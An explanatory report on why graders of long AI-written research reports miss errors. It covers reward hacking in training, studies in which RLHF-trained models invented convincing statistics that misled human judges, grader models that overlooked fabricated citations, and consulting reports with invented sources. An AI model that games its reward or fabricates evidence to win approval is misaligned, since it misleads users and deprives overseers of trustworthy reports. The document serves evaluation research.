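# Grading long AI-written research reports for accuracy when no one can check every claim

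## Long research reports and the limits of checking them

A research report here means a long document that an AI system writes to answer a research question after finding and reading sources. Several developers offer such systems, usually under the name "deep research". The reports can run past forty pages and contain hundreds of factual claims. A claim is any statement that someone could check and find true or false, usually a sentence or part of one. The grader is the person or AI model that judges how good the report is. A grader can check only a handful of the claims in an afternoon.

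Readers have always taken most of what they read on trust. Unchecked errors are a bigger problem in AI-written reports because developers use grades to train the writing system, and training favours whatever earns a high grade. If graders miss most errors, training does little to remove them and may well produce a system whose reports look more careful without being more accurate.

### How a system produces a report

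*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these systems, divides the work into four parts. The system first plans its queries by splitting the question into smaller ones. It can send them all at once, which is fast but prevents it from using early findings to correct later searches, or send them in order, building each on the last answer. It then searches, fetches pages and filters them. Because a long search finds far more text than a model can process at once, the system also has to manage a memory by storing notes, condensing them and discarding some. Finally, it writes the answer, with citations.

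Errors can enter at each of these points. Suppose the question is whether telehealth programmes reduce hospital admissions. The planner may leave out programmes that closed early. The search may return a press release and miss the evaluation behind it. A condensed note may drop the words "in one district". The writing step, working from that note, may then present a local result as a national one and attach it to the wrong citation, in a paragraph that reads as smoothly as any other.

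### How a grade becomes a training signal

The simplest grade is a whole-report grade, a score that the grader gives after reading the report through without checking its claims one by one. When a developer uses that score to train the writing model by reinforcement learning, the score becomes the reward, the number that training tries to increase. The model writes a report, the grader scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make text like the high-scoring attempts more probable.

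Grading the final answer works well when a question has a known short answer. Shi and colleagues describe a system called Rewrite-Retrieve-Read, in which the part that plans the searches is rewarded only if the documents it finds let a language model answer correctly. A forty-page report has no single correct answer to check against. For long reports, their survey lists other things to evaluate, including factual accuracy, verified citations, coherent structure and coverage of the key points. A grader can judge the structure by reading the report but has to consult outside sources to judge the rest.

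Suppose the model writes four reports on one question and the grader scores them 6, 7, 7 and 8. A common type of training algorithm subtracts the average, 7, which leaves −1, 0, 0 and +1. It then makes the text of the fourth report more probable and that of the first less probable. The +1 applies to the whole of the fourth report, so if 30 of its 400 claims are false, training reinforces those 30 along with the 370 true ones.

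People grade slowly, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements and hand out the rewards in their place. Usually they show people two reports, A and B, record which one each person prefers, and fit scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ so that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If reports A and B get equal scores, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%. The reward model learns to reward whatever distinguished the preferred reports from the others in the data. If people chose longer reports because they took length as a sign of diligence, the model will give higher scores for length.

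A report can seem thorough without being accurate. Accuracy means that the claims are true, the cited sources support them, and the conclusion follows from the evidence, with nothing missing that would change it. Apparent thoroughness is the impression of careful work that a report's length, citations, exact figures and polish give to someone who has not opened the sources. In human work the two tend to go together, since an author with ninety footnotes has usually at least looked for ninety sources. But a language model can write an invented reference about as easily as a real one.

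Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. It requires no intention to deceive. If extra citations reliably raise the grade and false claims rarely lower it, reinforcement learning will gradually favor extra citations.

### What a full check would cost

A forty-page report with ten claims on each page, for example, would contain 400 claims. To check one, someone has to find the cited source, locate the passage, read enough around it to understand it, and compare it with the claim. If each check takes 30 minutes, checking the whole report would take 200 hours, or five working weeks.

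That figure assumes that no claim is hard to check. A number that an author calculated from a public dataset, or a statement about what a body of research shows as a whole, can take hours. If 40 of the 400 claims need four hours each and the other 360 need half an hour, the total rises to 340 hours. Even then, the result is not certain, because expert checkers make mistakes too.

At half an hour per claim, checking every claim in a training run that grades 10,000 reports of 400 claims each would take two million hours, or roughly a thousand people working for a year. A grader with four hours per report can check eight claims, which is 2% of them. Automated checking greatly reduces the work, but someone then has to find out how often the automated checker is wrong.

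### What got past the readers of published reports

Large consulting firms have published reports with errors of this sort, sometimes for clients who paid a great deal. These cases are mainly useful as evidence of how long false claims can go unnoticed by readers. We can learn little from them about how often AI systems make mistakes, because people also worked on the reports and only Deloitte has acknowledged using AI for them.

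Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a 237-page report on penalties in the welfare system, which a government department put online in July 2025. The government paid 440,000 Australian dollars for it, according to ETSII UPM's *When AI «hallucinates»*, an account from a Madrid engineering school. By the same account, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found up to 20 errors, including academic works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Rudge complained that the report used colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy". The department said Deloitte had confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect, and the firm agreed to a partial refund (Fortune, 2025). A corrected version appeared in early October and disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service.

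A second Deloitte case took longer to surface. In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page health workforce plan that had cost it nearly $1.6 million. Six months later the *Independent*, a local news outlet, reported that the plan cited made-up papers and credited real researchers with work they had never done (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). One of those researchers, Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of the six supposed co-authors. Deloitte Canada promised "a small number of citation corrections" and stood by its recommendations. It said that AI had supported some of the citations but had not written the report. Heavier use of AI remains an allegation. At ten claims a page and half an hour a claim, checking the whole plan would have taken about 2,600 hours.

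The later cases come mostly from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and faulty citations, and so has a commercial interest in finding them. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines an October 2025 KPMG report on companies' use of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). GPTZero's investigators judged five of the report's 45 citations accurate. Another 28 had altered titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* says that four organisations named in the report (Transport for London, UBS, the Swiss railways and Britain's NHS) told the *Financial Times* that KPMG had described their use of AI wrongly. This evidence is more damaging, and it does not depend on GPTZero's software. KPMG removed the report, opened an investigation, and said it expects staff to verify sources. GPTZero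 infers that AI caused the errors, which is plausible given how regular they are.

A later instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, from the summer of 2026, examined four reports that PwC Middle East had published since 2024. One had been public since October 2024. Another promoted a PwC framework called "Citizen Pulse" and listed four governments as users, including Denmark's and Saudi Arabia's. GPTZero found no support for this in any of the cited pages and little sign that the framework exists, although PwC Australia had once run surveys under the same name. The *Financial Times* verified the findings, according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*. GPTZero's own detector also gave an 84% chance that AI wrote the whole "Citizen Pulse" report, but nobody has confirmed that estimate. PwC told the newspaper it was "updating a limited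 number of supporting citations". The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources* notes that PwC did not explain how the errors arose.

In November 2026, GPTZero flagged 15 of the 89 citations in a paper on AI in African agriculture that Accenture and IE University had published at least ten months earlier. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) gets its total by including flagged citations from two papers that Accenture researchers had posted on their own account. The article cautions that the 31 are not necessarily nonexistent studies, because GPTZero also flags real publications cited with wrong titles, dates or authors. Accenture said its review found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations (false statements or references that a model makes up), but declined to explain how it had reached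 that view. It will correct and republish the paper.

In each of these cases, an outsider found the problem. Expert readers do not reliably catch such problems either. Fortune (2026) reported that papers with invented citations had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and appeared in its proceedings.

### The kinds of error, and which of them show

Fake citations received press coverage, but a report can be wrong in several other ways, some easier than others to notice without opening the sources. GPTZero found the KPMG and PwC examples below, and Tech Times UK reported the Accenture one. The last two rows use made-up examples.

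| Kind of error | Example | Visible without opening the sources? |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | PwC gave China 13 million public charging points for electric cars; the cited agency's figure was 3.58 million | Only to a reader who already knows the figure |
| Invented source | The nonexistent academic works in Deloitte's Australian report | Rarely; the reference looks normal |
| Real source that does not support the claim | KPMG cited a 2019 railway press release, with no mention of AI, for the railway's use of AI agents | Rarely; here the date was a clue |
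| Faulty synthesis | KPMG merged an Austrian utility with a Swedish start-up that the utility's investment arm had funded | No |
| Overgeneralisation | Accenture's paper credited AI with detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador; the cited study concerned Africa | Only if the text is openly broader than its evidence |
| Omission | A review of a drug leaves out the largest trial, which found no benefit | No; it takes knowledge of the field |
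| Wrong conclusion | A report recommends a programme after showing that it costs more and achieves less | Yes, if the reasoning is bad; no, if good reasoning starts from false claims |

Checking that the references exist covers only one row of this table and can miss most bad citations. Across PwC's four reports, GPTZero counted only four citations that met its definition of a fake, while many more led to real pages that did not support the text.

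GPTZero checked the citations in the KPMG report twice, once for whether the reference was correct and once for whether the source supported the claim. Its two tables together show that only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 altered ones. Five is a tiny sample, and one of the failures looks like a misplaced footnote, but a grader who rewarded tidy references in that report would not have been rewarding accuracy. GPTZero's investigators did not try to verify every claim.

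Omissions are the hardest errors to catch for any method that starts from the text, since a report can pass a check of all 400 claims and still mislead through what it leaves out. Errors also differ in how much depends on them. A central claim is one that would change the report's conclusion if it were false, and Deloitte has in effect replied that no central claim was affected. Paoli reports that in Australia the firm wrote that its updates did not affect the findings or recommendations, which may be true. But in the Canadian plan, the invented papers had helped support cost-effectiveness analyses, which is a problem if the recommendations depended on cost. Somebody has to trace which conclusions rested on the bad citations, because counting them can't show whether a central claim was affected.

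## What human graders reward in long texts

The best evidence that people reward length for its own sake comes from an experiment on peer reviews, which are referees' written assessments of scientific papers. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took one review of each of ten papers from the NeurIPS 2022 conference and wrote a longer version that was no better. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, spelled out the answers to multiple-choice questions, and opened text boxes by restating the heading. The average review grew from 268 words to 755.

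Then 458 people who had refereed other papers at the conference, or overseen the refereeing, each rated one version, chosen at random. They had the paper but had not seen the original review. On a seven-point scale, the short versions averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. When one person rated the short version of a review and another rated the padded version, the padded one scored higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half (95% confidence interval 60% to 69%). If padding made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

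Whether 0.56 is a lot depends on how much reviews differ in quality to begin with. Goldberg and colleagues fitted a simple model to the thousands of other ratings they had collected at the conference:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score that evaluator $j$ gives review $i$, $f_i$ is the review's quality as far as evaluators agree on it, $b_j$ is how generous that evaluator is, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. The estimated variance of $f$ is 0.581, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.76, so padding raised a review's score by almost three-quarters of a standard deviation of quality. The variance of $\epsilon$ was about one and a half times that of $f$, so a single score reflects chance and personal taste more than the review's quality.

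If people comparing two reports chose the padded one 64% of the time, then under the reward-model formula in the previous section, the padded report's reward would be higher by $\ln(0.64/0.36)$, or about 0.58 points, even though the extra text adds nothing.

The evaluators also rated four qualities on five-point scales, and padding raised all four ratings. Coverage rose most, by 0.83. The rating for how well the review supported its judgements rose by 0.31, although the padding contained no new support. This suggests that using a rubric, a list of criteria to score one by one, may not keep length from affecting the score for accuracy.

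Authors were also biased toward reviews that favored their own papers. They rated reviews that recommended acceptance 1.41 points higher than reviews that recommended rejection, even when the two were similar in length and outsiders had rated them about equally. That difference is two and a half times the padding effect. A client may have a similar bias when grading a commissioned report that agrees with them, though this study didn't test that.

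The trial's evaluators were volunteers with nothing at stake, and graders whose decisions had consequences might read more carefully. The padding was harmless repetition, so the trial shows that people reward length, but it did not test whether they overlook errors.

### Citations, and the people reading them

For citations, the evidence comes mostly from votes. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a public website where a visitor asked a question, got answers from two anonymous AI models with web search, and could vote for the better one. In seven weeks they collected 12,652 votes. To find out which features of an answer went with winning, they added a term for those features to the same formula:

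$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta d)}}$$

Here, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two AI models, $d$ is the difference between their answers in some feature, such as length, on a normalised scale, and $\beta$ is how strongly that feature is associated with votes. For length, $\beta$ was 0.334, so between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on that scale wins about 58% of the time. For the number of citations, $\beta$ was 0.209, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55%.

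Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model split the answers in roughly 800 conversations into claims, open the cited pages, and judge whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations were nearly the same, at 0.29 and 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

This result is only a correlation, and an answer with many citations of either kind probably contains more information, some of it useful. Voters were also choosing the answer they liked better, and someone can prefer an answer without believing every footnote in it. Still, if voters had opened the sources and cared about what they found, irrelevant citations should have done noticeably worse than supporting ones.

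Researchers voting on scientific questions behaved differently. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar platform for questions about the scientific literature and collected over 20,000 votes. The 102 researchers in the first phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. The percentages in brackets below are the chance of winning that each coefficient implies for a one-unit difference between otherwise equal answers.

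| Feature of the answer | Search Arena (general public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Citations that do not | 0.27 (57%), irrelevant ones only | −0.154 (46%), irrelevant or contradicting |

Expertise is probably part of the explanation, since people who know a field can tell when a citation doesn't belong. But the people in the padding trial were experts too, and padding worked on them. SciArena also differed from Search Arena in ways unrelated to the voters. Zhao and colleagues removed bold text and bullet points, and both models in a pair wrote from the same 30 retrieved passages, so neither could win by searching better. They also put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, so outright contradictions may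 explain some of the negative coefficient. Neither team showed the same answers to both researchers and the public, which would isolate the effect of expertise.

The researchers' votes were consistent. A second expert agreed with the first 82% of the time, and people who judged the same pair again two weeks later gave the same verdict 94% of the time. But two experts can agree because the same things impressed them. Zhao and colleagues looked at 200 votes involving o3, the top-ranked model, and attributed its success to fuller discussion of the cited papers, more precise terminology, clearer structure and broader coverage. Readers can form an impression of all four without opening the cited papers.

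Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* and found that answers with more citations were less likely to win. Each standard-deviation increase in an answer's lead in citation count was associated with a 3.5-percentage-point lower chance of winning, while the same increase in the diversity of its citations was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance.

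How can the number of citations help slightly in one analysis and hurt in another, when both use votes from the same platform? The likely answer is in what Hou and colleagues held constant. They measured diversity as

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites eight sources once each has a diversity of 3. If it cites the same eight sources twice each, the count doubles and the diversity is still 3. Since their model includes both measures, the 3.5-point penalty describes what happens when citations pile up without bringing in a wider spread of sources. A plain count, like the one in the original SciArena analysis, mixes repeated references with new ones. So researchers may well like additional sources and dislike seeing the same few over and over.

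Hou and colleagues also controlled for an answer's length and for how much of its content was missing from the competing answer. In that model, unique content added 4.2 points, and length had no significant effect. This suggests that the researchers who graded the answers were rewarding extra substance, and that some of the apparent preference for length in other studies is a preference for content.

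The same paper's second dataset contains only 169 comparisons, in which people with doctoral-level training chose between answers to scientific questions. Here, by contrast, length helped, by 21.4 points, and unique content made no significant difference. All 169 comparisons were between the same two AI models, though, so the length effect could partly reflect a preference for one model. As in the first dataset, greater citation diversity helped, by 11.7 points, and a higher citation count hurt, by 6.5. People also penalised answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list, by 10.1 points. Readers can see that error on the page, unlike most of the citation errors in the consulting reports described earlier.

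There is little doubt that people sometimes reward empty length, because the padding trial showed it directly. It is less clear how strongly they do so with ordinary answers, because the vote studies cannot fully separate length from content. Their estimates of the effect range from undetectable to fairly large.

### How often people accept something false

Votes are a poor way to find out whether graders miss errors. To test this, researchers have to know which answers are wrong before they ask people to judge them.

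*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge correctness under time limits, using two tasks. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each decision about which answer was right. They could consult the passage and received double pay for a correct decision. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

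Even before the training that the experiment tested, people made many mistakes. They misjudged 41% to 43% of the answers about passages, where random guessing would have got 50% wrong, and 31% of the programs. They made these mistakes even though they used the full three minutes and the programmers wrote and ran tests.

The three-minute limit matters a great deal here. The correct answers came from several people who had read the same passages without a time limit, so the task was possible with more time. Experts who check individual claims at their own pace are more accurate than these graders but still far from perfect, as a later section discusses.

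Two smaller pieces of work suggest why errors get through, though neither can establish it. For *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three members of their own team rate answers from four chatbots over three rounds. The raters treated the number of references as a sign of credibility, regardless of their quality, and marked down one clear and complete answer for being brief. One chatbot, asked about seeing cherry blossom in Japan in mid-May, recommended three blossom festivals and mentioned only at the end that most of the blossom would be over. The raters rarely objected to misplaced information of this kind. The study had only three raters and did not measure an error rate, so it illustrates a problem that other studies have to demonstrate.

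*DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated contest between research systems. In one case study, the automated judge ranked a Perplexity system above one based on Claude, while people voting on Search Arena had ranked them the other way round. Gao and colleagues suggest that the voters were responding to Claude's better prose. In one example match, about which jobs pay more than software development, Claude's answer read well but gave managers' median pay as $169,510, apparently the previous year's figure, where the source had $171,200.

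That explanation is plausible, but no person voted on that match, and Gao and colleagues say only that a human evaluator "might" have preferred the fluent answer. The two systems were also just five rating points apart on the human leaderboard (1,130 and 1,125), a gap too small to need much explanation.

There is good evidence that graders miss errors when they are in a hurry. The consulting reports fit this pattern, since some went unchallenged for months before an outsider opened the sources. But these studies don't provide an error rate for a careful person who has a few hours to grade a long report.

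### When approval becomes the reward

Wen and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a developer trains a model on judgements like these, using the reward-model training described earlier, usually called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). For the passages, they tried two reward models, one fitted to judgements of this task and one to general votes from a public chatbot site. They had too few human judgements of the programs to fit a reward model, so they instead rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because their evaluators had tended to write only a couple of simple tests themselves.

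After training, people approved of the outputs more often, by 6 to 9 percentage points for the passages and 14 for the programs. The outputs were barely more correct than before. People also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
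| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained, people choosing between two answers accepted clearly more than half of its wrong ones, which is worse than guessing. The model had learned to invent more convincing statistics, pick helpful quotations from the passage, and keep its argument consistent. The earlier version had sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' tests. People spent at least as long on the new outputs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the change. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, the models' wrong answers misled people much less often.

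For a while this study was the standard demonstration that training on human approval teaches a model to mislead people, but it now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they describe as major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They argue that much of the published effect may come from those bugs. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims.

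They repeated only one setting, so the other results are in doubt but not overturned. The criticism is also about the training, so it gives no particular reason to distrust the error rates from before training, when people were already struggling. But it does mean nobody should quote the rise from 47% to 70% as the effect of ordinary RLHF.

Other evidence that training makes things worse is indirect. Wen and colleagues cite Singhal and others, who trained a model on a reward learned from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange and got longer answers of lower quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a run in which accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, but the grader was a language model. The argument about reward hacking in the previous section also predicts that training makes things worse, but not by how much. That will depend on the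 reward model, how long training runs, and what else the developer rewards.

### From two pages to forty

Almost none of this evidence concerns texts of forty pages, which is 16,000 words at 400 words a page. The padded peer reviews would fill about two pages. Average answer length in Search Arena ranged from 168 words for factual questions to 423 for creative writing. The people in Wen and colleagues' experiment read a passage of several pages but judged a short argument about it.

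SciArena includes the closest thing to a test on real research reports, a side study in which four researchers spent an hour with each of several commercial systems, including two deep research products. They found that the longer reports from those products sometimes contained more useful information for open-ended questions. Four people are too few to generalize from, but their finding suggests that a grader who marked reports down simply for being long would also make mistakes.

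Graders probably miss more errors in a long report. Someone with four hours for a report of 400 claims has 36 seconds per claim, including reading time. In a study by Wen and colleagues, people who had three minutes for a single question, with the source already open, did little better than chance. A grader with 36 seconds has to rely on citations, structure and apparent effort instead of checking the claim.

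The preference for length is harder to extrapolate. Search Arena's length coefficient for simple factual questions was 0.156, less than half the overall figure, so people seem to want length more when the question calls for it. Someone who asks for a forty-page report presumably thinks the question calls for a long answer. But padding that goes unnoticed in a two-page review may become tedious by page thirty, and a bored grader could start to prefer shorter reports. That would weaken the incentive to pad, but the grader still wouldn't have opened the sources.

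## What automated graders reward in long reports

An AI model can read a forty-page report in under a minute, so it avoids the time pressure that causes many of the human mistakes described in the previous section. Developers therefore often use a model as the grader. But unless the model can search, it must grade the report using only the text and what it learned in training.

### How a model grades a report

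The grader's prompt contains the research question, the report and instructions. The developer can have the grader score one report or pick the best of several. The developer can also supply a rubric or let the grader use its own criteria, and can add a reference, such as an expert's report on the same question.

A well-known example is RACE, the score that Du and colleagues (2025) designed for *DeepResearch Bench*, a set of expert-written research tasks. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, describe how it works. The grading model first writes its own rubric for the question. It decides how much weight, $W_d$, to give each of four dimensions, and lists detailed criteria within each dimension, with weights $w_{d,k}$. It then gives the report $R$ a score $s_{d,k}$ on every criterion, and does the same for a high-quality reference report $R_{\text{ref}}$. The weighted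 total and the final score are

$$S(R) = \sum_d W_d \sum_k w_{d,k}\, s_{d,k} \qquad\qquad \text{RACE}(R) = \frac{S(R)}{S(R) + S(R_{\text{ref}})}$$

If a report's weighted total is 8.1 and the reference's is 7.5, the RACE score is 8.1/(8.1 + 7.5), or 51.9 on a 100-point scale. A report as good as the reference gets 50, and a score of 60 requires a total one and a half times the reference's. Scores therefore bunch together. Two reports on how the world's wealthiest governments invest got 55.3 and 48.0, so the first report's total was about 24% above the reference's and the second's was about 8% below.

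The four dimensions are comprehensiveness (whether the report covers the important areas), insight (whether it analyses causes, effects and trends in depth), instruction-following (whether it answers the question) and readability. None of them is accuracy. The higher-scoring report on government investment gives the 2024 return of Norway's sovereign wealth fund as 13.1%. If it had given 31.1%, it would have been wrong but just as comprehensive, relevant and easy to read. A grader that noticed the error might lower the insight score, but none of the four dimensions requires it to check the figure. DeepResearch Bench has a separate measure for citations, FACT, so a developer who used only the RACE score as a reward would leave out the benchmark's assessment of sources.

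### What a planted error costs

In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) measured how much planted errors lowered a project's marks. The project came from a university assignment to download a dataset, analyse it with code and write a short paper about the results, graded on a 26-item rubric worth 108 points. Alexander took one high-scoring project, based on earthquake data from the US Geological Survey, made seven copies and put a different fault in each. Seven AI models then graded the original and every copy three times, with access to all the code and a record of what happened when it ran.

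The table gives each model's average mark, as a percentage.

| Planted fault | All seven | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 95 | 82 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Random numbers presented as USGS data | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Paper describes a latitude adjustment that the analysis lacks | 90 | 77 | 77 | 84 | 98 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
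| Wrong headline result | 92 | 82 | 87 | 89 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Data tests that test nothing | 92 | 80 | 88 | 92 | 93 | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| Wrong source named for the data | 93 | 83 | 90 | 91 | 94 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Paper promises a causal effect but estimates an association | 93 | 85 | 86 | 91 | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Broken reference to a table | 95 | 84 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 100 | 100 |

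Only the random numbers made much difference to the score, because the rubric gives zero overall to any project that uses generated data in its main paper. Six models applied this rule every time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the copy full marks every time, so the average was 14 out of 100. The rubric's other automatic zeros, such as the one for using a dataset from the website Kaggle, didn't apply to the remaining faults.

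The copy with the wrong main finding scored three points lower than the original on average, and Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Haiku 4.5 gave both the same mark. The rubric's weights probably explain some of this. Its item for results is worth 10 of the 108 points, so a grader who gave no points for it would lower the mark by only about nine percentage points, unless the error also lowered marks on other items. The missing latitude adjustment lowered marks more, but mainly those from GPT-6 Sol (15 points) and GPT-6 Luna (11).

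Marks also vary by chance. When the same model graded the same final submission three times, its marks differed by almost four points on average. Each average in the first column combines 21 gradings, which smooths out much of that variation, so the three-point drop is probably real. But a developer who graded each project once couldn't tell a drop that size from noise.

This test covered one project with seven faults, and Alexander could not afford to include the most expensive models, such as OpenAI's Astra. The graders saw the paper's source file rather than the finished PDF, which may have made the wrong headline figure harder to spot, because the correct figure comes from running the code. Still, they had more information than most graders of research reports, who would have to find and open the sources.

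The main part of Alexander's study is somewhat reassuring about outright fabrication. Haiku 4.5 wrote 21 first submissions, and 15 of them got zero because they used generated data while claiming it was real. The 21 submissions averaged 0 from GPT-6 Sol, 2 from Opus 5.5, and 54 from Haiku 4.5 itself. So strong models catch made-up data when they can read the code that made it and have a rule for handling it, but a weak model may not catch it even in its own work.

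### Flaws that a grader finds but does not score

If a planted fault barely changes the mark, the grader may have missed it, or noticed it and taken off very little. Alexander's marks don't show which happened. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examines both what the grader found and how it scored.

Researchers have proposed replacing research papers with "artifacts", packages of linked files that hold a project's claims, experiments, code and abandoned attempts. To test an AI grader for these packages, they planted five faults in each of 23 packages based on machine learning papers. The grader had to list the problems it found, rate how serious each one was, and score the package from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. It could not consult anything outside the package.

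| Planted fault | Found (of 23) |
|---|---|
| Claim that cites a nonexistent experiment | 23 |
| Claim recommending an approach that the project's own records list as a dead end | 23 |
| Narrow result restated as a universal one | 23 |
| Claim with no statement of what would disprove it | 21 |
| Experiment linked to a claim that does not exist | 5 |

The grader found 95 of the 115 faults, but its scores hardly reflected them. The project's own records contradicted 23 claims, and the grader labelled 22 of these as critical problems. The rubric prescribes a score of 1 when records contradict the claims and 2 when records are boilerplate, but the grader gave a 3 or 4 in all 22 cases. In 17 of the 23 packages, it also rounded its overall average up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance.

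Liu, Pei and colleagues conclude that a model should list a report's problems and a fixed formula should turn the list into a score. Alexander's results fit this, since the only fault that sharply lowered the score was the one with a fixed penalty. A developer who trains a writing model on the score alone would discard the list of problems, which is the more accurate part of the grader's output.

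The study tested only one grader, and contradictions are easier to find in a linked package than in forty pages of prose. The grader worked through the claims one by one, so it rarely came across experiments that had no matching claim. Omissions in a report are hard to catch for the same reason.

### Picking the better report

The earlier formula for a reward model uses only the difference between two reports' scores, so a grader that can tell which report is better can be useful even if its marks are inaccurate. Liu, Zhong and colleagues built DeepResearch RewardBench to measure how well graders pick the better report. It contains 866 reports in 331 comparisons: 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. Reports in the same comparison differ in length by no more than 10%, so a grader can't do well by picking the longest. The team tested 19 graders, mostly models from 2025 or earlier.

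| Type of grader | Picks the better of two | Ranks four in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Seven general-purpose language models, asked to compare | 75% to 92% | 21% to 61% |
| One small language model trained to grade | 50% | 9% |
| Nine reward models, most of which give each report a single number | 39% to 68% | 0% to 48% |
| Two chat models trained directly on preferences (a method called DPO), used as graders | 41% to 44% | 9% |

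Guessing would get 50% of the pairs and 4% of the rankings right. The reward models did much worse than general-purpose models that could write out their reasoning. GPT-4.1 had the top result on pairs, 92%, but it had also helped to score some of the reports at an early stage, so that figure may be slightly too high.

Comparing reports worked much better than scoring them one at a time. When the language models scored each report separately, their accuracy on pairs fell by 25 points on average, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 were right only about half the time. They tended to give every report 80 or 85, which produced many ties. Ties are also a problem for training. The algorithm described earlier subtracts the average score, so four reports that all got 85 would give the writing model nothing to learn from. But comparison was sensitive to order, and changing the order in which a model saw the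 reports shifted its accuracy by as much as seven points.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues examined 52 wrong judgements that three models made on 20 difficult comparisons, and attributed the mistakes to the following causes.

- In 33 cases (63.5%), the model judged the reports on qualities other than those in the rubric.
- In four cases (7.7%), the model lacked some knowledge and treated a true statement as false. Two reports on Chinese cinema correctly gave a film's takings as 154.46 *yi* yuan. A *yi* is 100 million, but the graders read it as a billion and decided that one of the reports had made the figure up. The other report contained the same figure, and they did not object to it there.
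- In another four, the model overlooked missing or invented sources. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred a report with no references to one with 40, praising its specific findings "even if the specific citations are not real".
- Four more came from a preference for length or structure. DeepSeek-V3 chose a report four times as long as its rival for its diagrams, code samples and headings, although the shorter one cited the official specification. (The 10% limit on length differences does not seem to have excluded this pair.)
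- In the remaining seven, all from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model gave no reasoning.

Making the grader more suspicious may not solve the problem, as the film example shows. A grader without access to sources can mark down a true claim because it is surprising, and research reports are supposed to contain recent facts that the grader has not seen.

### What the benchmark counts as correct

DeepResearch RewardBench's correct answers come from rubric scores. For some tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced RACE scores. For the others, which come from a benchmark called ResearcherBench, experts listed points that a good answer should make, and the model o3-mini decided whether each report made them. If $w_i$ is the weight of point $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when the report covers that point and 0 otherwise, the score is

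$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Three annotators who had or were studying for doctorates then ranked the reports. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the team dropped comparisons on which the annotators could not agree. But the annotators used the same rubrics, and the procedure did not include checking the reports' claims against their sources.

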